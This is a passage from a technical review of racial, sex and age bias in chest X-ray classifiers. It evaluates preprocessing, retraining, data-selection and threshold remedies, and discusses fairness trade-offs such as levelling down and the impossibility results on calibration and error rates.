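If cues to race are spread through the whole image, preparing the images differently before training might weaken them. Sutariya and Petersen tried three methods with a DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC-CXR. Masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping cuts the image to a rectangle containing the lungs. Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation evens out the contrast in small tiles of the image. The table shows the results on CheXpert, which the model had not seen in training.

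| Preparation | AUC for race | AUC for disease | AUC gap between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which weakened the encoding of race with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit was modest and appeared only on CheXpert. On new patients from MIMIC-CXR, cropping left the encoding of race unchanged (0.641 against 0.639) and slightly widened the AUC gap between races. Masking produced the weakest encoding on CheXpert but did not narrow the gap, which is another sign that the strength of encoding is a poor predictor of fairness. Sutariya and Petersen did not measure underdiagnosis rates.

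The low starting point is perhaps more interesting. New final layers predicted race from this model's features with an AUC of only about 0.64 in MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for the disease model of Glocker and colleagues in CheXpert. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but Sutariya and Petersen had already taken the precautions of using only frontal views, keeping one image per patient and varying the images during training, for example by rotating them.

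They judge that racial shortcut learning in single-disease models is minor, if it happens at all, mainly because such models encode race no better than a network trained on photographs. This is a reasonable reading of the frozen-network test, but the test cannot measure how much a model uses the little racial information it encodes. The judgement is also hard to reconcile with the shortcut that Brown and colleagues found for an enlarged heart.

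### Which mechanisms have experimental support

The X-ray view has the most direct support as a cause of the racial gap in underdiagnosis, because changing how the threshold was applied to each view changed the gap. Age and disease mix also have good support from the resampling, but matching patients is a statistical adjustment and cannot rule out other differences that go along with age. Brown and colleagues' experiments make an age-based shortcut a likely cause of the gap between age groups, at least when age and disease are strongly linked in the training data.

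The evidence that classifiers use race as a shortcut is mixed. Experiments show that a model's encoding of race can affect its error rates for an enlarged heart, but not that it causes ill Black patients to receive a "no finding" label. The closest evidence for that is the slightly wider gap in Glocker and colleagues' multitask model. A much better test would be to repeat the shortcut experiment on "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR and measure the underdiagnosis rate. The evidence that doctors' missed diagnoses cause the bias is similarly limited, because the experiments supporting it used deliberately wrong labels.

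The evidence for the remaining candidate causes is only correlational. Grey values predict race, and pneumothorax scores vary with chest drains, but no experiment has linked either to the underdiagnosis gap. Researchers have removed only one proposed cause, breast tissue, from the images, and the gap between the sexes remained.

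## From 2022: attempts to remove the gap by retraining

Researchers began testing remedies long before they agreed on a cause. Most change how the network learns, in the hope that the retrained model will make similar errors in every group.

A narrower gap does not necessarily help patients. Suppose a model misses disease in 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill white patients. Retraining could bring both rates to 19%, 25% or 30%. All three outcomes close the gap, but only the first helps anyone. The other two are examples of what philosophers call "levelling down", which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The rate of missed disease in the worst-off group is therefore the most important figure. It needs to be read alongside the false alarm rate, because any model can miss less disease by flagging more people.

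### What each method changes

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all patients, where the loss measures how far each score is from its label. Large groups contribute most to this average. To offset this, resampling shows the network images from small groups more often, while reweighting gives their losses more weight. In MIMIC-CXR, each Hispanic patient's image would count about eleven times as much as a white patient's.

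Making the groups equal in size can help if the network has learned too little from a small group, but it adds no new patients and leaves the share of healthy people in each group unchanged. In the earlier example of prevalence shift, the groups were equal in size, but their underdiagnosis rates still differed.

Worst-group training replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

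$$\min_h\,\max_g\,L_g(h)$$

Here $L_g(h)$ is the average loss of model $h$ in group $g$. The best-known version is group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO. It gives each group a weight $q_g$ and updates the weights after every batch of images:

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_k q_k\,e^{\eta L_k}}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. If two groups start with equal weights, $\eta$ is 0.1 and one group's loss stays 0.3 higher than the other's, that group will have 82% of the weight after 50 batches. The loss covers both healthy and ill patients, so the group with the highest loss may not be the one with the most missed disease.

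Just Train Twice needs no information about groups. It trains one model normally, then trains a second that gives extra weight to images whose labels disagree with the first model's predictions. Because labels such as "no finding" are unreliable, some of those images will be mislabeled ones that the first model classified correctly.

Other methods aim directly at equal error rates by adding a penalty to the loss:

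$$L(h)+\lambda\sum_{g,y}d\big(P(S\mid Y=y,g),\;P(S\mid Y=y)\big)$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between two score distributions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if healthy patients have the same distribution of scores in every group and ill patients do too. Underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis rates are then equal across groups at any shared threshold.

Adversarial training adds a second network that learns to predict the patient's group from what the first network computes. The first network learns to detect disease while making those predictions fail. In one version, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), the second network uses the first one's internal features.

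Race is difficult to edit out of the images because the cues are spread through the whole X-ray. The cropping, masking and contrast changes described earlier are simple attempts at this, and they changed the racial gap in AUC only slightly.

Finally, researchers can change the data by collecting more images from a chosen group or correcting labels. Only correcting the labels addresses annotation shift, because the other methods still train models on labels that omit the diagnoses doctors missed.

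### Nine methods on chest X-rays

Zhang and colleagues compared nine such methods with ordinary training on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They trained DenseNet-121 networks to predict "no finding", pneumothorax and fracture, and grouped patients by sex, age and ethnicity. For each method they kept the settings that gave the best AUC in the worst-off group. Their confidence intervals, unlike those in the 2021 study, account for the choice of test images.

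For "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, no method significantly beat resampling the groups to equal size on any measure. Resampling sometimes beat ordinary training, mainly in AUC, and sometimes beat training a separate model for each group. GroupDRO did not significantly improve results for the worst-off group. Just Train Twice seemed to give worse models with poorer calibration, perhaps partly because of the false labels.

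The researchers then tested three methods that aim at equal error rates, gradually increasing the penalty $\lambda$. A large enough penalty closed the gaps between ethnic groups, but AUC dropped considerably and calibration became much worse. Whenever recall for "no finding" rose, specificity fell, so the model flagged fewer healthy people only by clearing more ill ones. The result was more harmful than strict levelling down, because performance fell in every group, including the one the method was meant to help.

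The comparison may still have missed models that would help the most underdiagnosed patients. The oldest patients had the lowest AUC of any age group, so choosing settings by the worst-off group's AUC favours models that rank them well. It does not specifically help the young patients, whom the models most often wrongly label as healthy. The experiment with $\lambda$ avoids this problem because it shows results at every strength of the penalty.

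Zhang and colleagues recommend aiming for the best possible performance in the worst-off group rather than equal performance across groups. Developers can later equalise such a model's error rates by making it worse for everyone else, but it is much harder to start with an equalised model and improve it. They also argue that some gaps do not need correcting, for instance if older patients' other illnesses make their X-rays harder to read.

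### MEDFAIR and the choice between trained models

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) compared ordinary training with ten other methods, including resampling, GroupDRO and several that remove group information from the features. They trained more than 7,000 models on ten collections of medical images, ranging from 110 brain scans to the 370,955 X-rays they used from MIMIC-CXR. CheXpert was the only other chest X-ray collection.

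None of the ten methods was significantly better than ordinary training in overall AUC, in the AUC of the worst-off group or in the gap between groups. The same was true when the researchers tested the models on a different dataset from the one used for training. Some methods that had ranked above ordinary training when tested on the original dataset ranked below it on the new one.

This result is weaker evidence against the methods than it sounds. The statistical test compared the methods' average ranks across 20 combinations of dataset and attribute. With eleven methods in the ranking, a method had to average about 3.4 ranks above ordinary training to count as significantly better. A method that reliably helped with chest X-rays but did nothing for brain scans could easily have failed. The comparison also relied on AUC, which does not detect a gap that appears only at a shared threshold.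 Zong and colleagues measured underdiagnosis in ordinary models and found gaps in most datasets, but they did not rank the methods by it.

A more useful finding was that choosing differently between finished models improved AUC for the worst-off group. Developers normally train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best overall performance. Zong and colleagues also tried considering only versions in which no group could do better without another doing worse, and choosing from these the one with the best AUC in the worst-off group. Among three selection rules, this one had an average rank of about 1.5 for worst-group AUC, against about 2.5 for the usual rule. The difference was significant, and overall AUC did not fall significantly. Developers who already train several versions could adopt the rule with little extra work, though AUC is a weak guide to how often a model misses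 disease.

SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps and ignores patient groups, ranked highest for worst-group AUC, but its lead over ordinary training was not significant. Methods of this kind can improve results for every group and still widen the gap, because the better-served groups gain more. Zong and colleagues suggest accepting this wider gap in diagnosis, where one patient's gain does not harm another, but giving more weight to equality when allocating something scarce, such as intensive care beds. Triage has features of both, because the model is making a kind of diagnosis, but moving one patient up the reading queue delays others.

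### A limit on removing group information

There is a mathematical reason to expect little from stripping group information out of a model. Suppose that an image $x$ reveals the patient's group $g$, as chest X-rays nearly do for sex and race. Knowing the group then adds nothing to knowing the image:

$$P(Y=1\mid x)=P(Y=1\mid x,g)$$

A model that predicts this probability correctly has the lowest possible expected loss, both across all patients and within each group. Features without the group information contain less to predict from, so no model built on those features can have a lower expected loss in any group.

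Real networks fall short of the best possible model, so a method can still help if it keeps them from fitting a small group poorly. The argument also assumes that future patients resemble those in the training data and that the labels are equally good, so it may not hold at another hospital. It applies to the loss, not to errors at a particular threshold. Retraining can reduce missed disease in one group by lowering all its "no finding" scores, but raising that group's threshold for "no finding" can do the same, and both create more false alarms.

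### Closing the gap within one hospital

In 2024, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reported better results for a single hospital. The results came from 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR with six methods, including resampling, GroupDRO and DANN. The models covered four labels ("no finding", effusion, pneumothorax and enlarged heart) and four ways of grouping patients, with twelve settings and three random seeds for each combination of method, label and grouping.

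For each attribute, the team compared how often the models missed disease in two large groups: patients aged 18 to 40 with those over 80, Black with white patients, women with men, and Black women with white men. The gaps reached 30 percentage points for age. The team used the frozen-network test to measure how strongly each model encoded the patient's group. Models that encoded it more strongly had larger gaps.

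| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are more informative than a frozen-network test on a single model because they show how the gap varied with encoding. They do not show that encoding causes the gap, because a training setting that weakens encoding may also change the scores in other ways. Brown and colleagues found that models can encode age equally well and differ greatly in fairness, but that difference appeared between models trained on different data, so the finding is compatible with these correlations.

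The corrections worked well on new patients from the same hospital. For an enlarged heart, ordinary models' rates of missed disease differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients. GroupDRO and DANN closed this gap while keeping AUC similar, both overall and in the worst-off group. By that last measure there was no levelling down, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found it with large penalties.

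Other measures did get worse. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration error, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. Fairer models also had lower F1 scores and average precision.

Retraining would produce this result if it mainly shifted one group's scores, which can equalise error rates without changing either group's AUC. If the original scores had been calibrated, the shift would also miscalibrate them. The corrected networks may therefore have learned the equivalent of a separate threshold for each group, which a hospital could set directly without retraining. The team did not test this explanation.

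It is also unclear how much the corrections helped patients, because the paper mostly gives the size of the gaps, not the rate of missed disease in each group. Even with similar AUCs, a 20-point gap could have closed because the model missed fewer patients in the worst-off group, missed more in the other, or both.

*Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, published in 2023, also had mixed results. In MIMIC-CXR, its training methods narrowed the differences between groups defined by both age and sex, as measured by pair fairness, and AUC stayed about the same. In a collection of COVID-19 images, the differences narrowed but AUC fell.

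### The same models in new hospitals

The 2024 team then tested its MIMIC-CXR models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed well in Boston generally performed well elsewhere, but models that were fair in Boston were not as reliably fair elsewhere. For effusion, the gaps between age groups in Boston and in the new data were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.98. For pneumothorax, the correlation for gaps between combined groups of sex and race was −0.50, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three a weak positive one. The evidence on race is limited because only CheXpert, among the new collections, records it.

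A gap can appear in a new hospital even if the model had none before. If $u$ is the underdiagnosis rate, the gap between women and men at the new hospital is

$$u^{\text{new}}_W-u^{\text{new}}_M=(u^{\text{old}}_W-u^{\text{old}}_M)+(u^{\text{new}}_W-u^{\text{old}}_W)-(u^{\text{new}}_M-u^{\text{old}}_M)$$

In one case, the team moved an ordinary "no finding" model in the opposite direction, from Stanford's CheXpert to Boston's MIMIC-CXR. At Stanford, the gap between women and men was 0.1 points, too small to be significant. In Boston, the underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, making it 3.2 points higher for women. Correcting the model at Stanford could not have prevented this, because there was no significant gap to remove. A developer would have needed data from Boston, or some idea of how its patients and X-rays differed.

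The team looked for a rule for picking the models with the smallest gaps in new hospitals using only data from the original one. It first excluded models whose overall AUC was too low, then applied eight selection rules in 42 combinations of new dataset, label and attribute. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, DANN, which removes that information, transferred best.

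This makes sense if the models use group membership as a shortcut. For example, the link between age and disease may differ between hospitals, and a model that cannot detect age cannot rely on a link that does not hold at the new hospital. The limit described above does not apply here because the new patients come from a different population.

The paper makes DANN's advantage look more certain than it is. The reported p-value against ordinary training is about $10^{-117}$, but a rank test on two sets of 42 results could not produce a value nearly that small, even if every result in one set were better than every result in the other. The team probably applied the test to its 1,000 bootstrap resamples, in which case using more resamples would have made the p-value smaller. The 42 combinations also share datasets and models, so they are not independent. The average advantage is evidence for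 DANN, but it does not guarantee a benefit at any particular hospital. The team again measured the size of the gap, not the amount of missed disease.

### Choosing which patients to add

Changing the training data might reduce the gap more than changing the training method. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) introduced AEquity, a method for deciding which patients' data to collect next. It starts with a small sample, here 512 X-rays from Black patients and 512 from white patients. A frozen image-recognition network turns each X-ray into features, and a second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct them. AEquity estimates how many images the network needs from the way the reconstruction error falls as the sample grows. A higher estimate means a group is harder to learn.

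The method calculates this value for each group alone and for the two together. If combining the groups does not make learning harder, AEquity recommends collecting equal numbers of X-rays from both. Otherwise, it recommends concentrating on the group that is harder to learn. The researchers followed these recommendations up to a total of 30,000 X-rays, using existing images to simulate collecting new ones.

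The table gives AUCs for five of the nine findings they tested, with a ResNet-50 network that other researchers had pretrained on medical images.

| Finding | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after | Reported cut in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Edema | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 60.0% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 49.4% |
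| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 59.5% |
| Consolidation | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 29.0% |

The paper counts all five as reductions in bias, but the outcomes differ greatly. For collapsed lung tissue and edema, the model became much better at ranking Black patients and did not get worse for white patients. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because AUC fell among white patients and did not improve among Black patients, which is known as levelling down. For consolidation, the model got worse for both groups.

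The benefit was also smaller with a vision transformer, a stronger model whose AUCs were higher from the start. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended keeping the original mix of patients. AUC among Black patients rose for three of the other five, most clearly for pneumonia (from 0.771 to 0.784), and fell for two, most clearly for collapsed lung tissue (from 0.846 to 0.840).

One result directly concerns missed disease. For Black patients on Medicaid, the paper reports a 33.3% reduction in the false-negative rate, or 18.8 percentage points. In the text, this is a reduction in the rate itself, but in the accompanying table it is a reduction in bias, meaning the difference from white patients. Either way, the starting figure must have been about 56 points. If that was the rate, the model had missed more than half of the disease in this group and still missed more than a third after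 retraining. If it was the difference, it could again have shrunk partly because the model got worse for white patients.

AEquity can also suggest which of several possible labels treats groups most alike. The researchers tested this on health insurance data, where it suggested using the number of chronic illnesses rather than the cost of care as a measure of patients' needs. They did not test relabelling, the remedy most relevant to annotation shift, on chest X-rays because they had no better labels to use.

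### Retraining only the final layer

*From Detection to Mitigation*, from October 2025, describes a method that needs much less computation. The researchers froze a DenseNet-121, compressed its 1,024 features and replaced its final layer with XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They retrained about 20,000 parameters instead of 8 million. In the version that reduced bias most, they started with 15,000 labelled images and added 2,000 at a time, choosing those with the least certain predictions, until they had 35,000. The gaps narrowed both on CheXpert, which they used for training, and on MIMIC-CXR.

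These gaps are hard to interpret because the paper mainly compares groups by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common the disease is. A model that guesses at random has an expected area equal to the share of patients with the disease. In the paper's CheXpert data, 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of white patients had an enlarged heart, so even random guesses would produce a gap of almost 7 points. A model that ranked patients equally well in both groups would also usually show a gap. The paper reports an average racial gap of 8.7 points over four conditions before correction, and some of that gap may reflect different rates of disease.

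The paper does give rates of missed effusion for women, before and after the correction:

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.4% |
| After | 14.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% |

The gap fell from 2.3 to 1.0 points. The rate of missed disease fell by 1 point for White women, who had the highest rate, and by 1.1 points for Black women, but rose by 0.3 points for Asian women. The improvement for the worst-off group is small and, without confidence intervals, hard to distinguish from chance. The rates are also puzzling because the researchers say they chose thresholds to detect more than 95% of cases, which should leave less than 5% missed. They may have chosen the thresholds using other images. The experiments did not include "no finding", so they do not show whether the method would reduce the original underdiagnosis gap.

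### The August 2026 claim

On 27 August 2026, Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) announced a training method that narrows the gap in missed diagnoses without a loss of accuracy. The underlying study, *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* and had been public as a preprint since December 2025. It tested the method on skin and eye images, not chest X-rays.

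The researchers used models that learn to match images with written descriptions. For each training image, they calculated how much better it matched the correct description than the most tempting wrong one:

$$a_i=s_{i,\text{correct}}-\max_{j\ne\text{correct}}s_{i,j}$$

A large positive value means the model is correct with high confidence, and a value near zero means its confidence is low. The method adds a penalty if the distribution of these values differs between groups, such as young women and old men. It needs the patient's age, sex or race during training but not afterwards.

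On skin images, the new method raised AUC from 0.94 to 0.97 and cut the largest gap in sensitivity from 50 to 26 points. The researchers also counted the missed cancers in each group. Few of the chest X-ray studies count missed disease by group.

| Group | Cancers | Missed, ordinary training | Missed, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women up to 40 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Women 41–60 | 55 | 6 | 3 |
| Women over 60 | 67 | 12 | 9 |
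| Men up to 40 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Men 41–60 | 66 | 10 | 9 |
| Men over 60 | 170 | 28 | 21 |

Missed cancers fell in every group, so the gap did not narrow at any group's expense. Young women, who fared worst under ordinary training, gained the most, but this meant only three fewer missed cancers. The counts imply a gap of about 28 points before and 20 points after, which does not match the headline figures, possibly because those are averages over several training runs.

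Simple reweighting did almost as well, with the same AUC of 0.97 and a gap of 28 points. This is similar to the 2022 finding on chest X-rays that elaborate methods did not beat resampling. For glaucoma, the new method cut the gap from 41 to 31 points, but the increase in AUC from 0.71 to 0.72 was not significant.

The method would be worth trying on "no finding", but the labels could be an obstacle. The skin diagnoses came from tissue samples, follow-up or expert agreement, whereas software assigns "no finding" based on a radiologist's report. The new penalty compares the model's confidence in the recorded diagnosis across groups. If that diagnosis is wrong more often in one group, the method would push the model towards being equally confident in the mistakes.

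## From 2023: thresholds and calibration as the remedy

If some retraining methods work mainly by shifting one group's scores, a hospital could get the same effect by giving that group its own threshold. Before the dispute over chest X-rays began, Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) had shown what separate thresholds can achieve, using credit scores as an example.

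### What separate thresholds can achieve

Raising the threshold for "no finding" lowers the underdiagnosis rate and raises the overdiagnosis rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every combination of the two that a model can reach in a group, and each threshold corresponds to one point on it. A hospital can equalise the underdiagnosis rate alone by adjusting each group's threshold. Hardt and colleagues show that this is always possible if the curves are continuous.

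Equalising both error rates is harder, because it requires a point that lies on every group's curve. The invented groups A and B have the same curve and reach each point at different thresholds, so any point on it works. If the curves differ and do not cross at a useful point, the hospital has to randomise. It would decide at random, instead of using the score, for some patients in the group the model ranks better, until that group's results were as poor as the other's. Hardt and colleagues see a useful incentive in this, since a developer could then gain accuracy only by improving the model for the group it serves worst. Until the developer does so, randomising equalises the error rates only by making results worse for the better-ranked group.

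They also proved a limit that bears on the 2022 dispute over causes. They invented two cases, one where the best score uses group membership itself and another where it uses only a feature, such as income, that differs between the groups. Both cases produce the same joint distribution of scores, outcomes and groups, so no comparison of error rates can distinguish them. Separate thresholds can therefore close a gap whose cause is unknown, but closing it provides no evidence about the cause.

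### Measures that cannot all be equal

In the earlier example, raising group B's threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 gave it the same underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis rates as group A, but the false discovery rates were still 46.5% in A and 27.9% in B. A hospital that wanted its all-clears to be equally reliable in both groups would have to lower B's threshold to about 1.4, and would miss about 19% of the ill patients in B, compared with 6.7% in A.

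Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that this conflict is general. Her example was COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones, and its maker had replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal reliability made some difference in error rates unavoidable. Her formula is the one given earlier for the false discovery rate, here written $d$, solved for the underdiagnosis rate:

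$$u=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{d}{1-d}\times(1-o)$$

If $d$ and the overdiagnosis rate $o$ are the same in two groups, the underdiagnosis rate $u$ must be higher in the healthier group. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of the images of Black patients and 29% of those of white patients are labeled "no finding". A model with the same $d$ and $o$ in both groups would therefore have an underdiagnosis rate 1.5 times as high in Black patients as in white patients. Glocker and colleagues measured rates of 25% in Black patients and 19% in white patients, a ratio of 1.3. So a gap of the observed size can arise without the model being less reliable for Black patients, provided the labels are right.

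Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They asked for scores that are calibrated in each group, and for ill patients to have the same average score in every group, and likewise healthy patients. Call these averages $a$ for the ill and $b$ for the healthy. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the share of healthy patients, so

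$$\pi_g=(1-\pi_g)\,a+\pi_g\,b\quad\text{and therefore}\quad\pi_g=\frac{a}{1+a-b}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every group, so every group must have the same share of healthy patients. The only exception is a perfect model, with $a=0$ and $b=1$. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can be approximately met only if the shares are nearly equal or the model is nearly perfect. This probably explains part of why models with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration error in the 2024 retraining experiments.

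### Calibrated scores with unequal error rates

Another invented example shows why calibration does not equalise errors. Suppose a model gives every patient a "no finding" score of either 10% or 60%, and both scores are perfectly calibrated in groups C and D. The model labels everyone who scores above 50% as "no finding".

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scoring 10% | 900 | 500 |
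| Patients scoring 60% | 100 | 500 |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 40 of 850 (4.7%) | 200 of 650 (30.8%) |
| Overdiagnosis rate | 90 of 150 (60.0%) | 50 of 350 (14.3%) |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% |

Patients with a score of 60% have the same chance of being healthy in either group, and the model treats them alike. The underdiagnosis rate is more than six times as high in D only because D has more patients with that score. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. A group's error rates depend on how risk is distributed within the group, although a decision about a patient should depend on that patient's risk.

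To bring D's underdiagnosis rate down to 4.7%, the hospital would have to flag about 423 of the 500 patients in D who score 60%. It would catch 169 more ill people and needlessly flag 254 healthy ones. That may well be worthwhile, but it would then also be worthwhile in group C, where the hospital would still be clearing patients with the same risk. This is the best argument for a shared threshold on calibrated scores, and it also implies that the threshold in this example is too low for everyone.

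Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the right threshold from the costs of the two errors. If a missed illness costs $c_m$ and a needless flag costs $c_f$, the hospital should clear a patient only if the probability of "no finding" is at least

$$\tau=\frac{c_m}{c_m+c_f}$$

If a miss is three times as bad as a needless flag, the threshold for clearing a patient is a 75% probability of being healthy. The 2021 study instead chose its thresholds by F1. Clearing one more patient, who is healthy with probability $p$, adds $2p$ on average to the top of the F1 formula given earlier and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if $p$ exceeds half the current F1. For calibrated scores, the best threshold by F1 is therefore never above 50%, even though both errors seem to have equal weight in the formula.

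In the earlier example of prevalence shift, where 7% of patients in one group and 21% in the other were healthy, that threshold was 34%, which amounts to treating a miss as about half as bad as a false alarm. Raising it to 75% for everyone would cut the underdiagnosis rates from 2.5% and 9.2% to 0.2% and 1.3%, without needing to know a patient's group. But it would also raise overdiagnosis from 48.5% to 80% in one group and from 25% to 58% in the other, and a triage program that flags so many healthy people may not save a hospital much time.

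Whether it is fair to go further and set different thresholds on calibrated scores is a moral question. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) calls such thresholds unjustified differential treatment if they serve only to equalise error rates between groups with different base rates. It allows an exception where an error does more harm in one group. A missed tumour could well do more harm to a patient on Medicaid who has trouble getting a second appointment, though this would need evidence. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take the opposite view on base rates.

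Calibration is also a weak guarantee. A model that ignored the image and scored every patient by the share of healthy people in their group would be perfectly calibrated but useless for diagnosis. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank can exploit this to discriminate, by scoring applicants on their neighbourhood and ignoring their income.

Calibration is hard to compare between groups of different sizes. If 25 patients each have a score of exactly 50% and the score is right, the share who are healthy will still differ from 50% by about 8 points on average, by chance. With 2,500 patients, it will differ by about 0.8 points. The expected calibration error averages these differences without regard to sign, so they don't cancel out and a small group looks worse calibrated than a large one. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) found that this effect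 produced an apparent advantage for light-skinned patients in skin images. Even when two groups have equal calibration errors, as Zhang and colleagues found for Black and white patients, scores can be too high in one group and too low in the other.

### Ranking and false alarms in 117 models

Separate thresholds are a good remedy only if the model ranks patients about equally well in each group. For race, the evidence until recently came from single models. Sutariya and Petersen used one such model to demonstrate meval, their software for comparing subgroups. Where possible, they drew 35 positive images of each label from each racial group, which roughly balanced the mix of diseases. The model's racial gap in underdiagnosis is therefore less likely to have come from one group having more of the diseases that are hard to see, but they did not balance the groups by age.

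In August 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds more widely. They froze nine public encoders, which are networks already trained to turn images into features. For each encoder and each of 13 findings, they fitted a simple classifier to the features, which gave 117 models. Each model used one threshold for all patients. For every model, they compared the difference between the best- and worst-served racial groups with the difference expected from chance alone.

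| Difference between racial groups | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median difference in AUC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant difference in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false alarms, per 100 images without the finding | 12 | 6 |
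| Median expected by chance | 4 | 3 |
| Models with a significant difference in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |

Testing each hospital separately was important because pooling their patients could make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between races. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston, and most of the Asian ones came from Stanford. With the patients of all hospitals pooled, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC.

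Because the models detect diseases, a group with few false alarms has low disease scores, and at a shared threshold the models should also miss more disease in that group. The results mostly fit this. In MIMIC-CXR, the same racial group, most often Hispanic patients, had both the fewest false alarms and the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the models raised false alarms on a median of 13% of Hispanic patients' images without the finding and 28% of white patients'. They detected the finding in 50% and 70%, respectively, of the images that had it. The link was weaker in CheXpert (48 models, compared with 39 expected by chance), where Black patients most often had the lowest rates of false alarms and detection.

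However, the main concern for patients is missed disease, and no racial difference in sensitivity within either hospital was significant, probably because there were too few cases. The test data include only 552 Hispanic patients, few of whom will have had any given rare finding, whereas images without a given finding are plentiful. The study is therefore strong evidence that scores differ between groups, but weaker evidence that patients in the low-scoring groups go undiagnosed. It also left out the label "no finding", so it did not repeat the 2021 measurement.

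The lack of a significant AUC difference in any of the 117 models is weaker evidence of equal performance than it may seem. In MIMIC-CXR, the difference for a typical model had to be at least 0.082 to count as significant. Lotfinia and colleagues also measured their test's sensitivity by shuffling the racial labels and adding noise to one group's scores. The test detected a median AUC difference of 0.042 25% of the time, and one of 0.078 64% of the time. This check pooled both hospitals, so the tests within one hospital were probably less sensitive. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the groups to be equal. The 117 results are also not independent, because the models share encoders and test patients.

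The sexes also differed mainly in error rates. AUC differed significantly only in PadChest, a Spanish collection, for 8 of 54 models, seven of them for an enlarged heart. False alarm rates differed significantly for 93 of 117 models in MIMIC-CXR, 55 of 117 in CheXpert, and none of 54 in ChestX-ray14, where the 2021 pattern had also been absent.

### Age, insurance and the X-ray view

Age is different because a new threshold cannot fix differences in how well models rank patients of different ages. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant differences in AUC between age bands within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, and differences in false alarms in 116. Rafferty and Rajan had reported much larger AUC gaps. In their CheXpert results, AUC was 0.60 for patients under 40 and 0.88 for those between 40 and 64. In ChestX-ray14, it was 0.94 for the middle group and 0.61 for those over 65. Gaps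 that large are hard to reconcile with other studies, and the age group with the lowest AUC differs between the two datasets, but the studies agree that models do not rank patients of all ages equally well.

Age largely explained the differences between insurance groups. Patients over 60 account for 81% of the X-rays from Medicare patients, 28% from Medicaid patients and 32% from the privately insured. Within hospitals, 116 models had significant differences in false alarms between these groups, but that number fell to 18 when Lotfinia and colleagues compared only patients in the same age band. This doesn't refute the 2021 finding about Medicaid, which came from an analysis without Medicare patients, and splitting the data by age also makes real differences harder to detect.

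The racial differences were more robust. Averaged over the two hospitals, the difference in false alarms was significant in 114 models. It remained significant in 102 when comparing X-rays taken from the same view, in 103 when comparing patients in the same age band, and in 88 when controlling for both. Lotter's separate thresholds for the two views would therefore leave some of the racial difference in most of these models.

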